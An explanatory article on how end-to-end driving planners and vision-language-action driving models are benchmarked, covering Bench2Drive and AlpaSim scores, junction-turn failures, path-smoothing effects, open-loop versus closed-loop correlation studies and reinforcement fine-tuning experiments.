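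Because penalties multiply, the Driving Score also depends on route length. For example, a planner that runs three red lights in 1.5 kilometres scores (7 × 100 + 3 × 70) / 10 = 91 if that distance is split into ten routes with at most one violation each. If it is a single route, the planner scores 100 × 0.70³ = 34. This probably explains much of the gap between the camera-only TransFuser v6's scores of 91.6 on Bench2Drive and 43 on Longest6 v2, where routes average about 1.5 kilometres. CARLA's official validation routes average 12.4 kilometres, according to *PlanT 2.0*.

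### How the protocol changes the result

Researchers use two protocols for Bench2Drive. The CARLA protocol multiplies the route score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. The Bench2Drive protocol drops this penalty, allows more time for each route, and reports speed separately as Efficiency. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

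Wang and colleagues, who compared results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, report that Hydra-NeXt, a planner without a language model, scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol. Its success rate changes much less, from 48.20% to 50.00%.

The speed penalty doesn't explain every mismatch. For DriveAdapter, an older planner, Wang and colleagues list a score of 42.91 under the CARLA protocol, *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) lists 54.96, and Tang and colleagues list 64.22 in their comparison with PixelPilot. The last two scores differ by more than nine points, although both papers use the official Bench2Drive evaluation. All three papers list success rates between 30% and 33% for DriveAdapter, so the success rate seems safer to compare across papers.

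A model can score high on Efficiency and still drive badly. VAD has the highest Efficiency in Tang and colleagues' comparison, 157.94, meaning it drove more than one and a half times as fast as nearby traffic, but it completed only 15% of the routes successfully.

### VLA models and their rivals on Bench2Drive

Most of the scores below come from Wang and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues, who collected them from the developers' papers. The PixelPilot scores are from Tang and colleagues, and the Commit2Drive scores are from the paper that introduces it.

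| Planner | Language model | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeVLA | yes | 89.72 | 73.73% |
| SparseDriveV2 | no | 89.15 | 70.00% |
| MAPLE | yes | 88.30 | 70.50% |
| HiP-AD | no | 86.77 | 69.09% |
| SimLingo | yes | 86.02 | 67.27% |
| Drive My Way | yes | 82.72 | 71.56% |
| PixelPilot | yes | 79.14 | 58.87% |
| AutoVLA | yes | 78.84 | 57.73% |
| Commit2Drive | yes | 78.50 | 55.91% |
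| Hydra-NeXt | no | 73.86 | 50.00% |
| UniAD | no | 45.81 | 16.36% |

Other papers list SimLingo at 85.07, with the same success rate. AnchorVLA, at 89.92 and 77.28%, is slightly ahead of TakeVLA. TransFuser v6, which has no language model, beats them all even with cameras alone (91.6 and 79.5%). So a high score on this test doesn't require a language model, although developers expect one to help most in rarer situations.

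Driving models with larger language models don't score higher either. TakeVLA's language model has half a billion parameters and AutoVLA's has 3 billion. VDRive's has 8 billion, but VDRive scored only 66.25. These models differ in many other ways, and size may still help within one design. The VLA model ORION, for example, scores 77.74 in its standard version and 72.89 with a half-billion-parameter language model.

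Part of the gap between old and new planners comes from their training data. Planners on Bench2Drive learn by imitating a driving program that receives the true positions of everything in the scene. SimLingo learned from PDM-Lite, a program that itself scores 97.02, whereas many earlier planners learned from a weaker program. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes this difference and adds that the training data covers the towns used in the test. A high score therefore shows that a planner can handle short, difficult situations in familiar towns, but not that it can drive in a new town.

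*Bench2Drive-Plan* tests whether better perception would raise the scores by giving planners true positions and a detailed map instead of camera images. The best planner, PLUTO, scored 64.74, more than 20 points below SimLingo. Its score fell only to 61.37 when it received the output of VAD's camera-based perception instead of the true data. Giving VAD the true data raised its score from 44.31 to 48.76, while changes to its internal design and training raised it to 56.38. Perception wasn't the main limit for these two planners, though this may be partly because CARLA's images are easier to interpret than real ones.

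### Alpamayo in AlpaSim

NVIDIA's researchers tested Alpamayo-R1 in 75 AlpaSim scenarios of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes in total. They chose the scenarios for their dense traffic and many interactions. A drive ends the first time the car leaves the road or has a close encounter with another road user, and the AlpaSim score is the average distance driven between such events.

Reasoning text hardly changed the distance between at-fault events. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the distance between all events rose from 0.38 km (± 0.04) for the path-only model to 0.50 km (± 0.08) with reasoning. The at-fault distance is longer, at 0.87 km, because it excludes close encounters in which another car came up from behind, so such encounters must have been common. In AlpaSim, the car behind follows its recorded path and doesn't brake if the ego vehicle slows down more than the human driver did.

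Gao and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, on 433 AlpaSim clips, about 2.4 hours of driving. It scored 0.61 out of 1 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.65), while garage, a planner without a language model, scored 0.77. KE:SAI likewise found that its much smaller model outperformed Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo-R1 was scored on a different scale, so these results can't show how much Alpamayo 1.5 improved on it.

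Alpamayo 1.5 did worse in the other simulators. It scored 0.33 in HUGSIM, compared with garage's 0.46, and 19.4 out of 100 in Odyssey, compared with garage's 55.2. AlpaSim's scenes come from the same NVIDIA dataset as Alpamayo's training data, recorded with the same cameras, although 46 of the 57 AlpaSim turns that Gao and colleagues examined were in clips held out from training. (They couldn't check the other 11.)

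### Why leading models fail at simple turns

A simulator's overall score can hide a basic weakness in a driving model. The recovery experiments described earlier come from LaWanle (Chinese slang for "utterly awful"), a November 2026 benchmark that tests only left and right turns of about 90 degrees at ordinary junctions. Gao and colleagues used every suitable turn that the recorded human drivers made in AlpaSim (57), Odyssey (113) and HUGSIM (99). Many HUGSIM drives end before the car reaches the junction, so in that simulator they started the car shortly before the junction, under eight slightly different conditions.

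LaWanle scores driving from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres after it. A model fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure.

| Model | NAVSIM PDMS | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
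| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' model | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

No model passed four out of five turns in any simulator. The human's failures mostly came from replaying a recording. In HUGSIM, they were all collisions with added cars. In Odyssey, a corner of the car crossed the edge of the mapped road by less than 80 centimetres.

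The models' most common failure was leaving the road, while at-fault collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about a tenth of failures. Four of the models passed 33% to 56% of the turns in Odyssey, but 87% to 91% of straight stretches of the same length.

Small heading errors at the junction, as in the earlier rotation experiments, explain some of these failures. Gao and colleagues also found failures specific to individual models:

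- WA-JEPA, a planner that predicts how the scene will develop, largely ignores the navigation command. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right turned its plan by less than one degree, compared with about 80 degrees for UniAD and AutoVLA. On NAVSIM, which it trained on, the images almost always show which way the car will go, so it had little reason to learn the command.
- Alpamayo 1.5 often stalled in HUGSIM, in 30% of the scored runs. Near a turn on its route, its reasoning text mentioned turning only 9.5% to 17% of the time, and mostly described the car ahead, a traffic light or a stop.
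- garage depends on being shown the route. A version trained without route points passed 7 percentage points fewer turns in AlpaSim, 19 fewer in Odyssey and 29 fewer in HUGSIM, mainly because it didn't take the turn.

These problems do not show up in the NAVSIM scores. In NAVSIM scenes with turns, four of the models produced plans that counted as successful under a stricter rule in 86% to 95% of cases. In about half of these scenes, the car is already turning when the model starts to plan, so the model only has to continue the turn. In the others, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds and scores almost as well as one that turns.

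HUGSIM's own score doesn't reveal the problem either. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage passes 51%. Only 10% to 16% of the failed HUGSIM drives end at a turn, because added cars end many drives earlier.

Some of the differences in the table come from the simulators. Five models have a "home" simulator, one their developers used for training or reported results on. These models passed 64% of the turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. In the other simulators, a model may receive images that its own cameras would never produce. In Odyssey, up to 62% of UniAD's rear view was black because the simulator had no camera covering that area. The HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places, and only 4 of the 21 differences between pairs of models in HUGSIM are statistically clear. The ranking of the models is therefore much less certain than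 the gap between all of them and the human.

### Winning a challenge by smoothing the path

Zhang and colleagues won the HUGSIM Closed-Loop Driving Challenge with VaVAM and the path smoothing that had helped it on 34 scenes. On the full test set of 185 scenes, smoothing raised VaVAM's score from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100.

The method, called Endpoint-Constrained Optimization (ECO), fixes the car's last few actual positions and the final planned waypoint. It then moves the waypoints in between to minimise

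3·S + 8·C + 0.05·D

S measures how abruptly the car's movement and heading change from one waypoint to the next, C penalises sharp turns, and D measures how far the waypoints have moved from the original plan. Suppose a car on a straight road has waypoints at 0, 5, 10.6, 15 and 20 metres. The third is 0.6 metres too far ahead, so the car would have to speed up and then brake. S adds up the squared changes in the spacing between waypoints, here 0.6² + 1.2² + 0.6² = 2.16, and the total is 6.48. Moving the third waypoint back to 10 metres reduces S to 0 and raises D to 0.36, so the total falls to 0.018. The calculation took about 21 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

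Much of the gain came from comfort, which is part of HUGSIM's score. VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97 out of 100, while its collision score rose only from 52 to 54 and its average route completion from 40.9% to 45.2%. The gain also shrank as scenes got harder, from 36 points on easy scenes to 16 on medium ones and less than 3 on the two hardest levels.

AlpaSim has no comfort score, which makes it a useful check on the effect of smoothing. Smoothing raised VaVAM's score from 11.0 to 24.5 out of 100 and reduced its at-fault collisions from 18.0% to 15.2% of drives, although the car left the road slightly more often. Replacing AlpaSim's standard controller with a simpler one raised the score more, to 32.8 without any smoothing. Adding smoothing to the simpler controller raised it by another 6.4 points.

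### Where simulation differs from the road

CARLA's images are visibly artificial, and developers script its traffic by hand. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveE2E* that such scenarios can differ so much from real traffic that good results are weak evidence of how well a model drives on real roads. They reconstructed 15 junctions in Beijing inside CARLA and added 800 traffic scenarios taken from roadside cameras. This makes the traffic more realistic, but the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. Yu and colleagues decided against making these vehicles react because that would slow the tests and because current models of reacting traffic can behave erratically at busy junctions.

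Replayed traffic makes some tests unfair to cautious models. AlpaSim's at-fault score helps by excluding collisions from behind, but this also hides cases where the model braked for no reason, which can cause a real crash. HUGSIM, by contrast, steers cars into the ego vehicle in ways that real drivers rarely would.

Reconstructed images become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path. In the Alpamayo-R1 tests, NVIDIA's researchers excluded every event in which the car was more than 4 metres from that path. This avoids penalising the model for faulty images, but it can also remove the model's worst mistakes from the results. In AlpaSim's later challenge scoring, a drive instead fails if the car leaves a 4-metre corridor around the recorded path. A model can therefore fail for correctly following a route command to change lanes if the human driver stayed in the lane.

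Simulators can also contain errors. Gao and colleagues found that HUGSIM's controller used the wrong heading. The controller also stopped calculating after a fixed time, so the same drive could turn out differently on a busy computer. They corrected both problems, along with an error in how AlpaSim measured distance.

Closed-loop tests are also slow and noisy. A CARLA evaluation takes hours per model, and SimLingo's repeated runs showed how much the results can vary. Reconstructed scenes give steadier results when a drive is repeated, but there are few of them. In the 75 Alpamayo-R1 scenarios, the 6-percentage-point difference in how often the car left the road amounts to four or five scenarios.

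### Putting a human in the other car

A person driving another car in the simulator can react to the model in ways that a script or recording can't. *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, connected a steering wheel to CARLA to allow this. It tested SimLingo and three older planners, NEAT, TransFuser and InterFuser. The human drove in front of the model, blocked its lane, or cut in ahead of it.

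Cutting in was consistently the hardest situation, and most planners collided. NEAT controlled its speed most steadily. SimLingo's text sometimes mentioned irrelevant or nonexistent objects, and at other times described a sensible intention that the car didn't carry out. Several planners kept accelerating after a crash.

The thesis covers only three simple situations, and a person testing a planner may cut in more sharply than an ordinary driver would. The results therefore can't give a collision rate for normal traffic, but they do show failures that scripted cars rarely cause.

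## Studies that compare recorded-drive scores with simulated driving

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers would like to use open-loop scores instead. To find out whether they can, researchers score the same planners both ways and calculate the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that planners with high open-loop scores also drive well in closed-loop tests, and a value near 0 means that the two scores are unrelated.

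A developer might use an open-loop score to rank models, to check whether a model is improving during training, or to estimate how safely a car will drive. The evidence for each use differs.

### Findings from 2018 and 2023

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA from camera images, while a program controlled the speed. They saved each network at up to 11 points during training. For each saved version, they measured the steering error on recorded drives and the share of 25 trips that the car completed in an unfamiliar town.

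With recordings from one forward camera, the absolute correlation between squared steering error and success in simulated driving was 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances that the driver had to correct. With two more cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right, it rose to 0.77. These cameras show roughly what a car that had turned off course would see, so the test covered situations away from the driver's usual path.

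The correlation also depended on the error measure, rising from 0.39 to 0.61 on the single-camera recordings when absolute error replaced squared error. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the results with the worst offline scores, which probably lowered these correlations by removing the clearest differences.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first network had made a large steering mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

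In the same study, Codevilla and colleagues also compared versions of a model for six design decisions, such as the amount of training data, and checked in two towns whether the version with the lowest error drove best. The version with the lowest squared error did so in 6 of 12 cases, compared with about 4 expected from random choice. Using a measure that counts only errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, the lowest-error version drove best in 10 cases.

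Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a sharper conflict on nuPlan, where planners receive maps and the positions of road users instead of images. Their poster, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, gives these scores out of 100:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
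| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| Urban Driver | 76 | 44 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | 44 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score, yet it uses only the car's past motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. The rule-based PDM-Closed has the worst open-loop score but ties for the best closed-loop score.

PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's plan and uses a small network to adjust the later waypoints. The network adds 40 points to the open-loop score but nothing to the closed-loop score, because the car replans before it reaches those waypoints. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which counted both scores. According to Wang and colleagues, the top open-loop entry in that challenge did poorly in closed loop.

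The nuPlan benchmark paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), reports the same split between learned and rule-based planners. It adds that the simulated traffic keeps its distance using a formula similar to the one in the paper's best rule-based planner, which may favour that planner. PDM-Closed also uses this kind of formula, which may explain part of its lead.

### Comparing planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

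In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether newer open-loop scores agree better with results from simulated driving. They collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had both a PDMS on NAVSIM and a Driving Score on Bench2Drive.

The study first compared L2 error with the Driving Score for seven planners, measuring the error on Bench2Drive's own recordings. Because lower error is better, a useful error score would have a correlation near −1 with the Driving Score. The study reports −0.36 (p = 0.43), which is too weak to distinguish from chance with seven planners, but the figures in its table give about −0.14.

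Even that depends on one planner, TCP, which had by far the largest error (1.70 metres) and the lowest Driving Score (23.63). Among the other six, planners with smaller errors tended to drive slightly worse (the correlation between error and Driving Score was 0.37). L2 error can therefore identify a very weak planner without ranking the better ones. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with five planners in their reconstructed Beijing junctions. The blind AD-MLP had the largest error and the worst driving results, while VAD and UniAD did well on both.

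PDMS did much better in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The table lists the eight planners from lowest to highest PDMS.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Progress | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
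| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.02 |

The study uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the planners:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. SafeDrive is third by PDMS and fifth by Driving Score, so its d is 2. Four other planners differ by one place, and the remaining three have the same rank on both. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90 (p = 0.002).

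Among the parts of PDMS, progress had the highest correlation with the Driving Score (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and at-fault collisions (0.45). The correlation for at-fault collisions is low partly because the eight planners' scores on that part differ little, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5. The low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions matters less.

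Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas. Multiplying the collision, road and progress scores gave 0.90 again, and so did adding just the road and progress scores. Eight planners are too few to show which formula is best.

### Why SafeDrive falls behind

SafeDrive has the best scores of the eight planners for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but four others drove better in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's weaker driving there to excessive caution. They say a planner that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2% of its progress score on NAVSIM, but on a full route it can miss a green light, wait through the red one, collect penalties for slowness and run out of time.

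Their own data make this explanation doubtful. The Driving Scores in the table follow the Bench2Drive protocol, which has no slowness penalty and a looser time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, although both drove better than SafeDrive in CARLA.

SafeDrive's caution could still have hurt it in other ways, for example if it waited for gaps in traffic that never came. In NAVSIM, the recorded traffic doesn't make room for the car, so a planner that holds back avoids collisions. In CARLA, other cars can brake for it, and a planner that never relies on them to do so may get stuck.

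Chance may also explain part of the gap between SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt, which is only 7 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that scores vary by about 5 points between repeated Bench2Drive runs. The published totals aren't enough to settle the question, but counts of SafeDrive's infractions and timeouts on each route could be.

### Adding more planners

The correlation of 0.90 has other weaknesses. None of the eight planners is a VLA model. The planners also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Newer planners tend to do better on both benchmarks, so the correlation may partly reflect general progress since UniAD in 2023.

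A planner's two scores also come from separately trained networks, because developers normally train it on real recordings for NAVSIM and again on CARLA data for Bench2Drive. The correlation therefore shows that designs that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the other. It doesn't show that a network's PDMS predicts how that same network will drive.

Four more planners have published scores on both benchmarks:

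| Planner | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.84 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.02 |
| iPad | 91.7 | 65.02 |
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 64.96 |

AutoVLA, the only VLA model among them, fits the trend. Its PDMS lies between those of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, and its Driving Score is a little higher than theirs. Adding it to the eight gives a correlation of 0.87. However, Yang and colleagues list both scores in one row of their survey without stating whether the two scores come from the same configuration. One VLA model is also too few to establish whether the trend holds for VLA models in general.

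The other three fit badly. EvaDrive has the highest PDMS of all 12 planners but only the eighth-best Driving Score. With all four added, the correlation falls to 0.57. Wang and colleagues excluded planners whose two results came from different configurations, and the DriveDPO and EvaDrive pairs may also mix configurations. But the iPad scores come from one paper that used the same architecture on both benchmarks, and adding iPad alone lowers the correlation to 0.83.

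PDMS agrees even less with results from simulators built from real recordings. Gao and colleagues ran junction tests on a set of models, six of which have a PDMS. Across those six, the rank correlation between PDMS and the share of turns passed is −0.09 in AlpaSim, 0.09 in Odyssey and 0.14 in HUGSIM. *Lao Siji* reports a similar mismatch on whole drives, for an overlapping set of six models. DrivoR has the highest PDMS but ranks no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark. The two models given further closed-loop training lead on AlpaSim and Odyssey, but PDMS doesn't reflect their advantage. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and two of them trained in one of the simulators used for testing.

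The second stage of NAVSIM v2 should narrow this gap, as the side cameras did in the 2018 study. Cao and colleagues compared NAVSIM v2's scores with those from a closed-loop simulation. R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, was 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. These values correspond to correlations of about 0.89 and 0.84. The improvement is modest, and it doesn't apply to results that skip the second stage.

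### Following one model through training

During development, a team usually compares versions of one model, which removes many of the differences that complicate rankings of separate planners. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a camera-based planner with no language model. The paper compares open-loop scores with driving on Bench2Drive for 20 versions of this planner, saved during the second half of training.

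The overall open-loop score, which uses the PDMS formula, and the progress score both correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance. The collision, time-to-collision and comfort scores correlated negatively. For example, versions with fewer predicted collisions tended to drive worse. L2 error also correlated negatively, which is desirable because lower error is better.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the collision result arises because recorded traffic doesn't react. If a version merges in front of another car, that car brakes in CARLA but not in the recording. Their Bench2Drive scoring rules count any overlap with another object as a collision, whoever is at fault, so a version that never merges gets a better collision score on the recording, though it may fail to complete the route in CARLA. They suggest that the comfort result comes from Bench2Drive's many hazards, which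 require hard braking.

The negative correlation could have other causes. Bench2Drive reserves only 50 recorded clips for open-loop tests, so a few collisions could change how the versions rank. Progress and caution may also have moved in opposite directions as training continued, in which case the correlation would partly reflect how long each version had trained.

Wang and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from Waymo's 2025 study of scaling laws. Waymo trained models of one family with increasing amounts of data and computing. Both the open-loop loss and the rate of closed-loop failures fell along a curve of the form

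η(C) = a × C^b + K

where C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and K is a level that more computing can't get below. With made-up values of a = 8, b = −0.5 and K = 1, the failure rate would be 9 at C = 1, 5 at C = 4 and 3 at C = 16. A developer who knows both curves for a model family can use a cheap loss measurement to estimate how much a larger model would reduce failures.

The relationship between loss and driving performance didn't hold across different architectures, so a lower loss doesn't show that one company's model drives better than another's. Waymo's models forecast the motion of road users and weren't camera-based VLA models. Results for end-to-end planners are less encouraging. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite two studies in which more training data predictably improved open-loop scores, and note that these gains didn't reliably carry over to closed-loop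 driving.

### Two sources of the gap

Zhao and colleagues went further and tried to measure why open-loop scores fail to carry over. They took planners trained on NAVSIM, none of them a VLA model, and ran them in closed loop on *BridgeSim*, a platform built on the MetaDrive simulator. They divide the gap into two parts:

- Observational domain shift is the loss that occurs because the simulator's images look different from the training images.
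- Objective mismatch is the loss that occurs because training rewards a complete plan in a fixed scene, while a car in closed loop carries out only the start of each plan, replans, and affects other road users.

To isolate the effect of the images, the researchers changed only the images and kept every vehicle in the same position. The planners' paths moved much further from the expert's. The researchers then trained a small network to convert the planners' internal image features into ones resembling those from the training images, and this recovered much of the lost accuracy.

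The second part was harder to remove. The planners plan four seconds ahead. When simulated drives lasted longer than that, the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results widened and their correlation fell sharply. This fits the theory of compounding errors and means that a correlation measured on short drives may not hold on long ones.

Zhao and colleagues then changed how the planners choose between plans, without retraining them. The modified system scores several candidate plans over the planned period only. It also keeps the rest of the previous plan unless a new one scores higher, which prevents the car from switching back and forth between plans. In the table's results, other cars react to the ego vehicle. Zhao and colleagues' Driving Score combines NAVSIM v2's extended score with route completion, so it isn't comparable with Bench2Drive's Driving Score.

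| Planner | Driving Score, original | Driving Score, adapted | Route completion, original | Route completion, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 | 62.7 | 59.9% | 72.3% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 | 54.0 | 45.9% | 67.9% |
| RAP | 60.0 | 79.1 | 77.2% | 86.2% |

The changes raised the Driving Score by 17 to 22 points. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and getting further along the route, while the collision scores rose by less than two points. DiffusionDriveV2, a version of DiffusionDrive trained further with reinforcement learning, drove worse than the original both before and after the changes.

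Zhao and colleagues' finding that objective mismatch is the main cause depends partly on how they defined it. Their category includes everything except the look of the images, so it combines compounding errors, traffic that reacts to the car and a poorly chosen training goal. Lin and colleagues treat unfamiliar states and the training goal as separate problems. They also found that the change in images mattered little in open-loop tests. Cao and colleagues' test of reconstructed images suggests the same.

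### What a correlation can't show about safety

Even a perfect rank correlation would not show how safe any planner is, because it only compares planners with one another. If every planner crashed ten times as often in closed loop, their order would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1.

SafeDrive avoided at-fault collisions in about 99.5% of recorded NAVSIM scenes but completed 42.4% of simulated Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. The tests differ too much for a developer to calculate the second number from the first.

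The benchmarks also contain far too little driving to establish a low collision rate. NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes of four seconds each add up to about 13.5 hours. Even if the scenes were independent samples of ordinary traffic, a planner with no collisions in them would have a result statistically compatible with one collision every four and a half hours. A collision-free run over Bench2Drive's 33 kilometres would only rule out a rate higher than about one collision every 11 kilometres, and only for driving in CARLA.

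## Experiments that change what the model is trained to do

The correlation studies mostly compared planners that differ in many ways at once. Training experiments change how one model learns and test it before and after, so they show more directly whether a higher open-loop score means better driving. Most start with a model that has already learned by imitation and train it further, which Yang and colleagues call post-training.

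### Reinforcement fine-tuning step by step

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model learns from scores for its own plans instead of from the human driver's path. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the training of language models. One training step has four parts:

1. The model receives the inputs for one recorded moment, o, and samples a group of plans τ_1, τ_2 and so on, for example eight.
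2. A program gives each plan a reward r_i, such as its PDMS.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average r̄ and divides by the standard deviation s. This gives the plan a weight, A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s.
4. Training changes the network's parameters in the direction of the average of A_i × ∇log π(τ_i | o), where π(τ_i | o) is the probability that the model gives to plan i. Plans with positive weights become more likely, and plans with negative weights become less likely.

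In the earlier scene with the wobbling cyclist, suppose the reward is RFS and the model samples four plans, assigning each a probability of 25%. Suppose also that one small update multiplies each probability by e^(0.1 × A) and rescales them to add up to 100%.

| Sampled plan | Reward | Minus average | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left around the cyclist | 9 | +3 | +1.41 | 28.7% |
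| Slows and stays behind | 7 | +1 | +0.47 | 26.1% |
| Stops much too early | 4 | −2 | −0.94 | 22.6% |
| Continues straight and passes very close | 4 | −2 | −0.94 | 22.6% |

The needless stop and the near miss become less likely by the same amount, because both get the minimum RFS.

Now suppose all four sampled plans pass very close to the cyclist and each gets a 4. The average is also 4, so every difference is zero and the model isn't updated, even though all its plans are dangerous. The same happens when all four plans are equally excellent. GRPO can only teach a model to prefer one of its own plans over another, so the plans' scores have to differ.

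Developers therefore add random noise to make the samples vary and choose scenes where the model sometimes fails. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, researchers from Toyota and the University of North Texas fine-tuned a planner on 1,512 NAVSIM moments. After half of these moments, the planner crashed, left the road or stalled.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. If four good plans score 0.981, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.979, their weights are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best plan leads by only 0.001, but its weight is as large as that of the plan that moves left around the cyclist. When a model is already good, training can follow tiny score differences that have little to do with driving quality.

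### What the reward adds

Poutine scored higher than AutoVLA on the WOD-E2E leaderboard, with an RFS of 7.99 against 7.56. This may be partly because Poutine was trained with RFS itself as the reward, while AutoVLA's reward was ADE.

RFS should work better than ADE as a reward. If the human driver stayed behind the cyclist, an ADE reward would make the model less likely to move left, even though raters gave that path a 9, while RFS would give credit for both paths.

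But the gap of 0.43 can't be credited to the reward alone, because the two models also learned from different driving data. Waymo's changes to NaiveEMMA improved its result by 0.25 on an internal test without reinforcement learning. Poutine also had an advantage because it trained on the score that the leaderboard measures. To isolate the reward's effect, developers have to keep the starting model and the data fixed and change only the reward, as the Toyota team did in an experiment described below.

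Many developers use PDMS as the reward, since a program can calculate it for any plan on a labelled recording. Others train a second network to judge plans. This network can assess qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a lane change looks natural.

### Whether open-loop gains carry over to driving

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, the same team (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. They scored the models on NAVSIM, then ran them in closed loop for four seconds on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. They carried out the plans in two ways. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car to exactly where the plan put it. The table gives the change in PDMS, in points out of 100, for three VLA models.

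| Model | NAVSIM, open loop | Closed loop, controller | Closed loop, playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | +4.2 | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| Qwen-Drive | +2.6 | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +10.8 | +18.6 | +15.6 |

All three improved in closed loop with the controller, but when the simulator played their plans back, two of them got worse by more than they had improved with the controller. After the fine-tuning, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

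One possible reason is that the fine-tuned plans are rougher. The average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the controller smoothed out most of this, so the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The roughness therefore barely lowered the score on NAVSIM, which also uses a controller. Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that this causes the reversal. Playback is also less realistic than using a controller, because a real car can't jump to a planned position. Still, a gain that depends this much on the software that executes the plan may not carry over to another vehicle.

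In *Beyond the Benchmark*, open-loop and closed-loop results moved in opposite directions even with software that tracks the plan. The team took a released camera-based planner that isn't a VLA model, trained it further on 13 kilometres of recorded city driving, and then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. The closed-loop test had 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the released planner failed on them in open loop. A video-generating network supplied the camera images.

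| Training | Open-loop score | Events driven successfully | Events with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 69.8 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| + imitation of local human driving | 78.4 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| + reward for the whole plan | 80.9 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| + reward for the drive that results from replanning | 76.3 | 94.4% | 2.6% |

The planners in the last two rows start from the same imitation-trained planner and use the same recordings, so the difference of 16 percentage points comes from how the reward is calculated. The reward for the whole plan gave the highest open-loop score and the worst driving.

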